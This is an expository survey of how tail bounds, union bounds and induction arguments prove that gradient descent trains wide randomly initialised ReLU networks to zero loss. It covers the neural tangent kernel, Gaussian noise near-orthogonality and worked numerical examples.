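# Concentration inequalities and induction arguments in proofs about training randomly initialised neural networks

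## The training problem and the structure of the proofs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a programmer gives the weights random starting values and measures the error, which is how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the desired outputs. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In practice the error on the training examples often falls to zero, even when experimenters replace the true labels with random ones. Classical optimisation theory gives little reason to expect this, because its strongest guarantees cover bowl-shaped error functions, and a neural network's error is not bowl-shaped as a function of its weights.

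Since 2018 theorists have proved that gradient descent succeeds on sufficiently large networks, and many of their proofs combine concentration inequalities with mathematical induction. A concentration inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity lies far from its typical value. Theorists use these inequalities to show that the random starting weights very probably have certain regular properties. They then use induction, which involves no further randomness, to show that if those properties hold after t steps of training, they still hold after t + 1.

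### The network and its update rule

Much of the theory grew up around one small network, which Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, analysed. It takes an input x of d numbers and has a single hidden layer of m neurons; m is the width. Neuron r has a weight vector w_r, computes the inner product w_r·x, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron therefore contributes nothing when its inner product is negative. The output is

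f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x).

Each w_r starts as an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Each output sign a_r is +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed, so gradient descent changes only the w_r. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, defends training only the w_r as arguably the simplest choice that still leaves a non-convex problem. Training only the a_r would make the problem convex.

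There are n training examples (x_i, y_i). Every input has length 1 and every label is at most a constant in size. With u_i = f(x_i) for the current prediction on example i, the loss is L = ½ Σ_i (u_i − y_i)², and one step of gradient descent with step size η is

w_r(k+1) = w_r(k) − η (a_r/√m) Σ_i (u_i(k) − y_i) 1{w_r(k)·x_i ≥ 0} x_i.

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. So example i pushes neuron r only if the neuron is on for that example, and the push runs along x_i with a size proportional to the current error. The record of which neurons are on for which examples is the activation pattern. (ReLU has a kink at zero and no derivative there; Du and colleagues simply take the formula above as the definition of the gradient, which is also what software does.)

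Because of the factor 1/√m, the gradient for each neuron's weight vector is of order 1/√m, so no single weight vector moves far in a wide network. The m small movements can still add up to a change of order one in the output.

### An equation for the predictions

A wide network can reach zero loss with many different settings of its weights, but all of them give predictions equal to the labels. Du and Rangarajan (2022), in *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, give this as the reason to track the vector of predictions u = (u_1, …, u_n) instead of the weights.

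The derivation is cleanest for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which dw_r/dt = −∂L/∂w_r. By the chain rule, du_i/dt is the sum over neurons of (∂u_i/∂w_r)·(dw_r/dt). The first factor is (a_r/√m) 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0} x_i. The second is (a_r/√m) Σ_j (y_j − u_j) 1{w_r·x_j ≥ 0} x_j. On multiplying them the signs disappear, because a_r² = 1, and what remains is

du/dt = H(t)(y − u), where H_ij(t) = (x_i·x_j) · (1/m) Σ_r 1{w_r(t)·x_i ≥ 0 and w_r(t)·x_j ≥ 0}.

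The n-by-n matrix H(t) is the kernel matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at the two inputs, which here equals the similarity of the inputs times the fraction of neurons that are on for both. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. The equation is exact, but it is less simple than it looks because H(t) changes whenever a neuron switches on or off for some example.

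At the start, the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs is an average of m independent yes-or-no outcomes, and it settles towards a probability as m grows. Putting the probability in place of the fraction gives the expected kernel matrix H∞. For inputs of length 1 it has a closed form, which Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write as

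H∞_ij = x_i·x_j (π − θ_ij)/(2π),

with θ_ij the angle between the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is λ0. It is never negative, and Du and colleagues proved that it is strictly positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

λ0 is small when the training data contain near-duplicate inputs, which are hard for the network to tell apart. The diagonal entries of H∞ are always 1/2. For two training inputs at 60 degrees to each other, the off-diagonal entry is ½ · (2/3) · ½ = 1/6, so the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, and λ0 = 1/3. If the angle is only about 8 degrees (inner product 0.99), λ0 drops to roughly 0.027.

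### Why a positive eigenvalue is enough

The squared length of the error vector y − u changes at the rate

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u) ≤ −2 λ_min(H(t)) ‖y − u‖²,

where λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose λ_min(H(t)) stays at or above λ0/2 throughout training. Then the right-hand side is at most −λ0 ‖y − u‖², the product e^(λ0 t) ‖y − u(t)‖² can never increase, and therefore

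‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖².

The error shrinks exponentially. With λ0 = 1/3, this bound guarantees that the squared error falls by a factor of 1000 by about time 21; with λ0 = 0.027, it guarantees this by about time 250. Requiring only λ0/2, rather than λ0, leaves room for the kernel to differ somewhat from H∞ at the start and to drift during training.

λ0 governs only the slowest part of the error. Arora and colleagues showed that when the network is wide and the starting weights are small, the loss after k steps is close to ½ ‖(I − ηH∞)^k y‖², so each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ. In the 60-degree example, two equal labels lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2/3, and the network fits them faster than two opposite labels, which lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/3. They also found that on two-class subsets of the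 image datasets MNIST and CIFAR, true labels line up with the large eigenvalues much better than random labels do, which accounts for the slower training on random labels.

### The 2018 theorem, and how to read it

Everything now depends on keeping λ_min(H(t)) above λ0/2, and Du and colleagues found conditions under which it stays there. Their theorem for gradient descent, with steps of finite size, runs as follows. Take inputs of length 1, bounded labels and λ0 > 0. Choose a failure probability δ. If the width is m = Ω(n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³)) and the step size is η = O(λ0/n²), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialisation, for every k = 0, 1, 2, …,

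‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k ‖u(0) − y‖².

In the theorem of Du and colleagues, a single finite width suffices for any accuracy. Two results from the same year came close to this. Jacot and colleagues described the training of infinitely wide networks with smooth activations over a finite time. Li and Liang proved a finite-width theorem for a different loss, but the required width grew with the desired accuracy. Later work has greatly reduced the required width under other assumptions. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) recounts that, for logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky needed a width of only a power of a logarithm.

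The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" refers to one random draw, made before training starts. For all but a fraction δ of possible draws, the inequality holds at every training step. The theorem gives no information about the remaining draws, so it does not by itself bound the average error, which a few very bad draws could dominate. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) sets the predictor to zero whenever the draw falls outside the guarantee, and then derives a bound on the expected error from the high-probability one.

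A smaller δ makes a theorem's requirements stricter, by an amount that depends on the proof. Going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.01 multiplies the required width in the 2018 theorem by 1,000, because of the factor 1/δ³. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds, to keep the proof clean, and expected sharper ones to improve the dependence. When δ appears inside a logarithm, the same change has little effect. For n = 1000, it raises log(n/δ) only from 9.2 to 11.5. Some theorems fix the failure probability instead of leaving δ free. The theorem on random starts in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) holds with probability at least 1 − 2/n, so the guaranteed probability rises as the training set grows.

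a = O(b) means that a is at most some absolute constant times b, a = Ω(b) means that it is at least some constant times b, and a = Θ(b) means both. Theorems rarely give the constant. A tilde, as in Õ or Ω̃, also drops logarithmic factors, which are not always small. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) requires, among other things, that d ≥ C n² log(nm/δ) (log T)², where T is the longest training time its theorem covers. In tilde notation that is Ω̃(n²). With n = m = 1000, δ = 0.01 and T a million steps, the logarithms multiply n² by about 3,500, not counting C.

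### Random weights and random data

Only the starting weights (with the signs a_r) and the training data can be random in this set-up. Once both are fixed, gradient descent on the full training set is deterministic.

Du and colleagues hold the data fixed and take probabilities over the weights only. Zhu (2026) does the same in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, which gives a version of the argument for the smooth activation tanh, verified with the proof-checking program Lean. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) also takes this approach, and shows that a width of order log n can suffice when the inputs are orthogonal. A theorem of this kind covers any dataset that meets its condition, including one with random labels, but by itself it gives no information about inputs outside the training set.

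A bound on the error at new inputs requires the data to come from some distribution, so both the data and the initial weights are random. Kou and colleagues generate each example from a fixed signal vector and a Gaussian noise vector. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, draw inputs uniformly from the sphere. As the bilevel paper points out, λ0 is then also random, so the proof needs a lower bound on it that holds with high probability.

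Proofs usually deal with the data first. The starting weights are independent of the data, so one can show that the training inputs are well behaved, hold them fixed, and then bound the weights as if the inputs had been chosen in advance. For example, Kou and colleagues bound the lengths of the noise vectors before they bound the inner products of the weights with them. The weights are no longer independent of the data after the first update.

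### Good event, induction, conditions

Proofs of this type first define a good event, the set of random draws on which every bound needed at the start holds at once. The theorist uses tail bounds to limit the probability that each requirement fails, then adds these probabilities to bound the chance that any of them fails. Kou and colleagues collect the results of a whole appendix into one event with probability at least 1 − 7δ and state everything after it conditional on that event. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) uses the term "good run" for a joint draw of signs, weights and data that meets all requirements, and its lemmas about training begin "Under a good run".

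The next part of the proof is a deterministic argument on that event, which has to avoid circular reasoning. The loss falls because the kernel matrix stays close to its starting value, the kernel stays close because the weights hardly move, and the weights hardly move because the loss falls fast enough for the gradients to die away. Induction avoids the circularity by assuming all three up to step t and deriving them at step t + 1. Gradient flow has no next step, so its proofs use a first-exit argument, which considers the first moment at which a bound could fail and shows that it does not fail there. In the version of his paper that Zhu first submitted for review, the bound on weight movement was still an assumption, but the published theorem derives it. Zhu also had to prove that the gradient flow exists and is unique, which informal proofs usually take for granted.

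The conditions on width, input dimension, step size and initialisation scale come last. These conditions allow the induction to close, and the theorist generally finds them by running the argument with unspecified quantities and working out what would make each inequality true. The two quite different theorems below follow this plan.

| | Du and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of chance | Starting weights and signs | Starting weights and data |
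| Good event | H(0) is close to H∞; few neurons are near their switching point; the initial error is moderate | Noise vectors are nearly orthogonal; starting weights overlap little with signal or noise; enough neurons are on for each example |
| What the induction carries | Exponential decay of the training error, for all steps | Bounds on how much signal and noise the weights have absorbed, up to a time limit |
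| Main conditions | Very large m, small η | Large d, small initial weights, small η; m need only exceed a logarithm |

A theorem's conditions also determine which kind of training it describes. Du and colleagues assume networks wide enough that training is lazy, meaning the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialisation. Telgarsky warns that practical training seems to violate the usual requirements of this regime almost immediately, perhaps within one or two steps of gradient descent. Kou and colleagues assume small initial weights, which take training outside the lazy regime, and their induction tracks what the weights learn.

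## Tail bounds for weights and data, and the union bound

Each requirement in a good event is that some random quantity, such as the length of a noise vector or the number of neurons active on an example, lies within a stated distance of its typical value. A tail bound limits the probability that a given requirement fails. Proofs need thousands of these requirements to hold at once, so the most important feature of a tail bound is how fast it weakens as the permitted failure probability shrinks.

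### Four tail bounds and what they cost

The simplest tail bound is Markov's inequality. If X is never negative, then P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t, where E denotes the average. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that X is at most E[X]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the form that proofs use. This bound grows as 1/δ, and the 1/δ³ in the 2018 width condition of Du and colleagues comes entirely from steps of this kind.

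Applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of X gives much better bounds. A random variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ if E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(s²τ²/2) for every real number s. A Gaussian variable with variance τ² satisfies this with equality. For any s > 0, the event X ≥ t is the same as the event e^(sX) ≥ e^(st), so Markov's inequality gives

P(X ≥ t) ≤ e^(s²τ²/2 − st).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = t/τ², where it equals e^(−t²/(2τ²)). So X is at most τ√(2 log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is 3.0τ for δ = 0.01 and only 5.3τ for δ = 10⁻⁶.

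Hoeffding's inequality is the version for sums of bounded terms. A mean-zero variable confined to an interval of length c is sub-Gaussian with parameter c/2, and when independent variables add up, so do the squares of their parameters. If S is a sum of independent terms confined to intervals of lengths c_1, c_2, …, it follows that

P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/Σ c_k²).

Kou and colleagues use it to count active neurons. Their network has m neurons with positive output sign and m with negative, and a given noise vector activates each neuron with probability 1/2. If m ≥ 50 log(2n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every example's noise activates at least 0.4m neurons whose output sign matches the example's label. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this requires m ≥ 496.

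The squared length of a Gaussian vector is a sum of squared Gaussians, and these are not sub-Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian g, the average of e^(s(g²−1)) is infinite as soon as s ≥ 1/2. Such a variable is sub-exponential: the inequality E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(s²τ²/2) holds only for |s| ≤ 1/b, for some b > 0. Bernstein's inequality covers sums of d independent variables of this type:

P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−min(t²/(2dτ²), t/(2b))).

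The deviation bound therefore grows as √log(1/δ) for moderate deviations, as in the sub-Gaussian case, and as log(1/δ) for extreme ones. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the version of Bernstein's inequality for bounded terms uses their variance. Suppose each of 100 labels is independently wrong with probability 0.1. At δ = 0.01, the number of wrong labels is within 16 of the expected 10 by Hoeffding's inequality, and within 12 by Bernstein's.

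For squared Gaussians in particular, Laurent and Massart proved a bound with explicit constants. Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026), in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*, use it in a weighted form: for independent standard Gaussians g_k and non-negative weights a_k, with a_max the largest of them, and any x > 0,

P(Σ a_k(g_k² − 1) ≥ 2√(x Σ a_k²) + 2x a_max) ≤ e^(−x).

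The sum also falls below −2√(x Σ a_k²) with probability at most e^(−x). The table shows three upper bounds on the squared length of a vector with d = 10,000 standard Gaussian coordinates. The squared length has mean 10,000, and each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's inequality applied to the squared deviation from the mean.

| Bound | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
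|---|---|---|
| Markov | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Chebyshev | 11,414 | 151,421 |
| Laurent–Massart | 10,438 | 10,771 |

### Many requirements at once

The union bound is the inequality P(A_1 or A_2 or … or A_N) ≤ P(A_1) + … + P(A_N). If each of N requirements fails with probability at most δ/N, they all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. So, with at least that probability, N sub-Gaussian quantities with parameter τ all stay below τ√(2 log(2N/δ)) in absolute value. At δ = 0.01 the bound is 3.3τ for a single quantity and 5.4τ for ten thousand, an increase of about 65 per cent.

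The union bound weakens the estimate only modestly when the tail is exponential. The inner product of two independent noise vectors with d = 10,000 standard Gaussian coordinates has mean 0 and standard deviation 100. With 100 vectors there are up to 10,000 pairs (i, j). If each pair may fail with probability 0.005/10,000, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the inner products are below 141,000, which is useless because each vector's squared length is about 10,000. A Gaussian tail bound gives 780, as derived below.

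The union bound does not require the events to be independent. For example, the inner products of ξ_1 with ξ_2 and of ξ_1 with ξ_3 both depend on ξ_1, but the probability that either tail bound fails is still at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Strong dependence can make the union bound loose, because the failures then tend to happen together and the sum counts the same outcomes more than once.

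In practice a theorist treats δ as a budget. For a network with L hidden layers and d inputs, Dick and colleagues allow each of the L weight matrices after the first a failure probability of δ/(4L), and each of the d columns of the first matrix δ/(4d). Together these use up half of δ. The bound on the matrix norms is then a multiple of

√(width in) + √(width out) + √(2 log(8L/δ)).

At width 1,000, the first two terms add up to 63. At δ = 0.01, increasing the depth from 10 to 1,000 layers raises the third term from 4.2 to 5.2.

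The logarithm from the union bound is no longer small when the number of requirements is exponential. Dick and colleagues also need a bound that holds at every point of the input cube, which has infinitely many points. They cover the relevant set of directions with a finite net, apply the union bound to the net, and extend the result to nearby directions by continuity. The logarithm of the net's size grows at least as fast as the dimension, and their required width contains the term L³d²(1 + log d).

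Because these bounds grow only logarithmically in 1/δ, a proof can also require a very small failure probability δ. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent comes to rely on a misleading feature instead of the true one. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ = d^(−C) for a large constant C, so log(1/δ) is only C log d. The width must be between log⁵ d and d^C, up to factors that grow with d. At such widths, a union bound over all neurons adds only another multiple of log d.

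### The standard list for Gaussian noise and weights

Let ξ_1, …, ξ_n be independent noise vectors whose d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σ². Let w_1, …, w_m be the starting weights, with variance σ0² per coordinate. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) paired a fixed signal vector with noise of this kind that is always orthogonal to the signal. Kou and colleagues dropped the orthogonality requirement. The bounds below recur across this literature with small changes in the constants.

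*Lengths.* Spend δ/2 of the budget on the 2n requirements that no squared length is too large or too small. With x = log(4n/δ), the chi-square bound gives, for every i,

σ²(d − 2√(dx)) ≤ ‖ξ_i‖² ≤ σ²(d + 2√(dx) + 2x).

If d ≥ 24x, every squared length lies between σ²d/2 and 3σ²d/2, which is all that most proofs use.

*Cross terms.* Hold ξ_j fixed. The inner product ⟨ξ_i, ξ_j⟩ is then a Gaussian variable with variance σ²‖ξ_j‖², which is at most 3σ⁴d/2 by the previous step. It exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(3σ⁴d)). Choosing t = 2σ²√(d log(4n²/δ)) makes this at most δ/(2n²), and the union bound over n² pairs spends the other half of the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the lengths are as above and, for all i ≠ j,

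|⟨ξ_i, ξ_j⟩| ≤ 2σ²√(d log(4n²/δ)).

Kou and colleagues have 6n² instead of 4n² because they split δ into three parts and use the third for the inner products of the noise with the signal. More importantly, squared lengths grow like d, while cross terms grow like √d because their d summands have random signs and largely cancel. Independent noise vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal in high dimension.

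*Weights against noise.* The same conditioning works here. Given ξ_i, the inner product ⟨w_r, ξ_i⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ0‖ξ_i‖, and there are mn neuron-point pairs. When the lengths are as above, with probability at least 1 − δ every one of these inner products satisfies

|⟨w_r, ξ_i⟩| ≤ 2σ0σ√(d log(2mn/δ)).

*A matching lower bound.* Some proofs also need at least one neuron to start with a sizeable positive inner product for each example. Cao and colleagues, for instance, use the activation max(z, 0)^q with q > 2, under which a neuron that starts ahead also grows faster. A single neuron's inner product falls short of half a standard deviation with probability 0.69. Given ξ_i the neurons are independent, so all m fall short with probability 0.69^m. A union bound over the examples gives n · 0.69^m, which is below δ once m ≥ 2.72 log(n/δ). For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, 26 neurons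 are enough. Then, for every i,

max_r ⟨w_r, ξ_i⟩ ≥ σ0‖ξ_i‖/2 ≥ 0.35 σ0σ√d.

The largest inner product is thus known up to a factor of order √log(mn/δ). Bounding how often an inner product lands very close to zero calls for anti-concentration instead.

Kou and colleagues state the lower bound for all n examples assuming only that m is at least of order log(1/δ). This condition is too weak, because n must appear inside the logarithm. Their main theorem assumes m ≥ C log(n/δ), so the slip does not affect its conclusion.

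Another requirement on their list instead sets a minimum sample size. They need every neuron to be active on at least n/8 training examples of its own sign, and they guarantee this when n ≥ 32 log(4m/δ). At δ = 0.01, this requires 192 examples even for m = 1. The numerical example that follows uses n = 100, which is too small for that lemma at any width, although it satisfies all the bounds derived above.

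### One hundred points in ten thousand dimensions

For σ = 1, n = 100, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the squared lengths all lie between about 9,350 and 10,670. For the cross terms, log(4n²/δ) = log(4,000,000) ≈ 15.2, so each is at most 2√(152,000) ≈ 780 in absolute value. The angle between any two noise vectors is therefore within five degrees of a right angle.

Training does not meet the cross terms one at a time. Gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to each weight vector, so the noise that a neuron has absorbed has the form Σ_j c_j ξ_j. Its inner product with example i is

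c_i‖ξ_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} c_j⟨ξ_j, ξ_i⟩.

The first term is the neuron's response to what it has learned from example i itself, and the sum is interference from the other examples. If a proof uses only the fact that no coefficient exceeds some c in absolute value, it must allow for every cross term having the largest possible size and an unfavourable sign. Rounding the 99 other examples up to 100, the interference could reach 78,000c, while the example's own term is about 10,000c. The estimate therefore fails by a factor of nearly eight, even though the vectors are almost perpendicular.

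For the interference to stay below the example's own term, the crude sum requires n · 2√(d log(4n²/δ)) ≤ d, which means

d ≥ 4n² log(4n²/δ) ≈ 608,000.

Assumptions of the form "d at least n² up to logarithms" come from this calculation. Kou and colleagues' condition on d comes from the same sum, with an extra factor of (log T)² because their coefficients can grow as large as 4 log T over T training steps. Some earlier conditions were much stronger. For example, with q = 3, Cao and colleagues need d of order m⁴n⁴ up to logarithms.

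The crude sum is pessimistic about both the sizes and the signs of the cross terms. It treats every cross term as if it were as large as the largest of ten thousand, about 780, when a typical one has absolute value 80. The absolute values in one row therefore add up to about 7,900, not 78,000. Even if every sign is unfavourable, the example's own term is still larger than this sum, and it stays larger until the dimension falls to about 0.64n² ≈ 6,400. So the logarithm and most of the constant come from the method of proof, but any argument that allows arbitrary signs still requires a dimension of order n².

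The bound is also pessimistic because it allows the coefficients to have arbitrary signs. If they all had size c and signs independent of the noise, the interference would be only about 1,000c, and d of order n log n would suffice. But the coefficients come from training on these same noise vectors, so a proof cannot simply assume independence.

Simulations by Kou and colleagues suggest that the behaviour their theorem describes also occurs in much lower dimensions than the theorem requires. They trained networks with m = 10 on n = 20 examples for 100 steps, in dimensions from 100 to 1,100. With C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem would require a dimension of about 84,000. In the run they show in detail, with d = 100, the training loss went to zero while the test error reached 0.1, the best possible with a tenth of the labels flipped.

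### Bounding the whole Gram matrix

The n² inner products are the entries of a single matrix, the noise Gram matrix G, with G_ij = ⟨ξ_i, ξ_j⟩. Let N be the n-by-d matrix whose rows are the noise vectors, so that G = NNᵀ and the eigenvalues of G are the squares of the singular values of N. A standard result, which Dick and colleagues also use, bounds the singular values of a Gaussian matrix directly. For σ = 1 and d > n, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²/2), all of them lie between

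√d − √n − t and √d + √n + t.

In the example, t = 3.26 gives δ = 0.01, and the singular values lie between 86.7 and 113.3. The eigenvalues of G are therefore between about 7,500 and 12,800, whereas the separate entry bounds do not rule out an eigenvalue of zero. The required dimension is also smaller. Every eigenvalue of G stays above d/4 if √d ≥ 2(√n + t), which here means d of about 700.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, use this bound in a proof that needs only an input dimension d of order n, where earlier work on similar questions needed n² log n. Their data are a signal plus Gaussian noise, with k of the n labels flipped. They show that gradient descent fits all the labels, and that the network still classifies nearly all new examples correctly when d/k is large.

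1. Because N has no very small or very large singular values, there is a short linear classifier that fits every label. It uses the signal direction for the clean examples and a noise component of length about √k for the flipped ones.
2. Gradient descent ends with weights whose Euclidean length is at most C/(α√m) times that of the shortest linear classifier fitting the data with the required margin. Here α > 0 is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs.
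3. If the network had learned little of the signal, its noise component would have to fit the clean examples as well, which takes a length of order √n. When k is a small enough fraction of n, this contradicts the length bound, so the network must have learned the signal.

Each step concerns the Euclidean length of a whole vector, which the bound on the Gram matrix G controls well. For any coefficient vector c, the bound gives ‖(G − dI)c‖ ≤ C√(nd) ‖c‖, which is a small fraction of d‖c‖ when d is a large multiple of n.

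The same inequality does not help when a proof needs a statement about each example separately. If all n coefficients have size about c, the coefficient vector has length about c√n. The inequality then bounds the interference on a single example by C√(nd) · c√n = Cn√d · c, which is smaller than the example's own term, cd, only if the dimension is again at least of order n². The bound on G is useful for a single example only when the length of the whole coefficient vector is comparable to that example's own coefficient.

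Proofs for the ordinary ReLU usually track each example separately. Kou and colleagues have to show that a neuron initially active on the noise of an example with its own label stays active on it, because an inactive neuron gets no further gradient from that noise. Under a leaky ReLU, every example whose loss is still positive moves every neuron by at least a fraction α of the full amount. Karhadkar and colleagues can therefore prove convergence with an argument like the classical one for the perceptron, which works for any linearly separable data and does not use orthogonality. Their bound on training time grows like 1/α² and the number of flipped labels they can tolerate is of order α²n, so the guarantees become vacuous at α = 0.

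Neither approach covers input dimensions smaller than the sample size. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) leaves open when a network with enough weights to fit its data can fit noisy labels and still predict well if there are more training examples than input coordinates. Karhadkar and colleagues still require linearly separable training data.

### Heavy tails and correlated coordinates

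The bounds in this list also hold for sub-Gaussian coordinates, with different constants. For example, a lemma in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions on dimension and sample size, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Coordinates of ±1 are even easier to handle because every squared length is exactly d. At n = 100 and d = 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality limits the cross terms to about 550.

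Heavy-tailed noise can behave differently from Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Suppose each coordinate equals +100 or −100 with total probability 1/10,000 and is otherwise 0, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. In dimension 10,000 the average squared length is still 10,000, but about 37 per cent of the noise vectors are identically zero. The first item on the list therefore fails, even though the cross terms have small variance.

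Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, work out what remains when the coordinates have only r finite moments, with r between 2 and 4. Their subject is linear classifiers, but their lemma concerns the data alone. For uncorrelated coordinates it gives near-orthogonality when

d ≥ C max{n^(8/r) δ^(−4/r), (n/δ)^(2/(r−2))}.

For r = 4 this is Cn²/δ. The requirement again grows as a power of 1/δ because, without exponential tails, the proof has to rely on Markov's inequality. The sum of the squares of all the cross terms has mean at most n²d, so it is at most n²d/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Its square root, n√(d/δ), is small compared with d only if d is much larger than n²/δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the required dimension by ten, whereas in the Gaussian calculation it adds about 15 per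 cent.

The constants are also large. For coordinates with the fourth moment of a Gaussian, the lemma requires d of about 4.3 billion at n = 100 and δ = 0.01. With C = 1, the formula gives 100 million for three moments and one million for four. These conditions are sufficient, and data with so few moments may well behave better than the lemma guarantees.

Unequal lengths matter less. Hashimoto and colleagues allow each noise vector its own random scale factor, which changes its length but not its direction. They divide every vector by its length and need only the resulting directions to be nearly orthogonal. But proofs that follow gradient descent on a ReLU network often use nearly equal lengths, which Kou and colleagues rely on to show that the losses of different examples fall at similar rates.

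Correlation between coordinates makes independent noise vectors less nearly orthogonal, even when the data are exactly Gaussian. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, and let ‖Σ‖_F be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A noise vector has average squared length tr(Σ), and the inner product of two independent noise vectors has standard deviation ‖Σ‖_F. The effective dimension is therefore (tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖_F)², which equals d when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Hashimoto and colleagues state their conditions in terms of the ratio tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖_F.

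The ratio can be tiny. If 10,000 coordinates each have variance 1 and every two have correlation 1/2, the average squared length is still 10,000, but ‖Σ‖_F is about 5,000. A typical cross term is then fifty times larger than before and the effective dimension is 4, because every noise vector has a large component along one common direction. Adding more coordinates of the same kind would leave the effective dimension near 4.

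*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that the minimum-norm linear predictor that fits noisy data exactly can also predict well, depending on two measures of the effective rank of the covariance matrix. For this to happen, the number of directions that are unimportant for prediction must be much larger than the sample size.

When the correlation comes from a single common direction, a proof can treat that direction separately. In the example above, removing that direction leaves 9,999 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and the whole list applies again. Signal-plus-noise models similarly keep the shared component out of the noise. This works less well when the eigenvalues of Σ fall off gradually. If the k-th eigenvalue is 1/k, the effective dimension of 10,000 coordinates is about 58. Removing the ten largest directions raises it only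 to about 495, far below n² = 10,000 for a sample of 100.

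## Concentration of the kernel matrix at initialisation

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires the kernel matrix H(0) at initialisation to be close to its expectation H∞, with ‖H(0) − H∞‖ ≤ λ0/4, where ‖M‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix M. Weyl's inequality says that λ_min(A) ≥ λ_min(B) − ‖A − B‖ for symmetric A and B, so λ_min(H(0)) ≥ 3λ0/4. The proof needs the smallest eigenvalue to stay above λ0/2 during training, which leaves a margin of λ0/4 for the matrix to change. Some papers assume a bound on the initial deviation instead of proving one. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025), for instance, assumes a deviation of at most λ0/2 and cites earlier work for the claim that a large enough width guarantees it.

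### One random matrix per neuron

Let A_r be the n-by-n matrix whose entry (i, j) is x_i·x_j if neuron r is on for both inputs, and 0 otherwise. Then

H(0) = (1/m) Σ_r A_r.

The starting weights are independent, so the A_r are also independent, and each has mean H∞. Each neuron therefore gives one noisy measurement of H∞, and the width acts as the sample size. *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019) used this view to apply bounds from random matrix theory.

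The elementary proof treats the entries one at a time. For a fixed pair (i, j), H_ij(0) is an average of m independent terms, each equal to 0 or to x_i·x_j, so every term lies in an interval of length at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|H_ij(0) − H∞_ij| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

By a union bound over the n² entries, with probability at least 1 − δ every entry is within √(log(2n²/δ)/(2m)) of its mean. The norm ‖M‖ never exceeds the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Hence

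‖H(0) − H∞‖ ≤ n √(log(2n²/δ)/(2m)),

and the right-hand side is at most λ0/4 once m ≥ 8n² log(2n²/δ)/λ0². Du and colleagues state this as m = Ω((n²/λ0²) log(n/δ)). Their appendix sets the failure probability of a single entry to n²δ where the union bound needs δ/n², but the next line of the proof follows from the correct value, so the slip is only a misprint.

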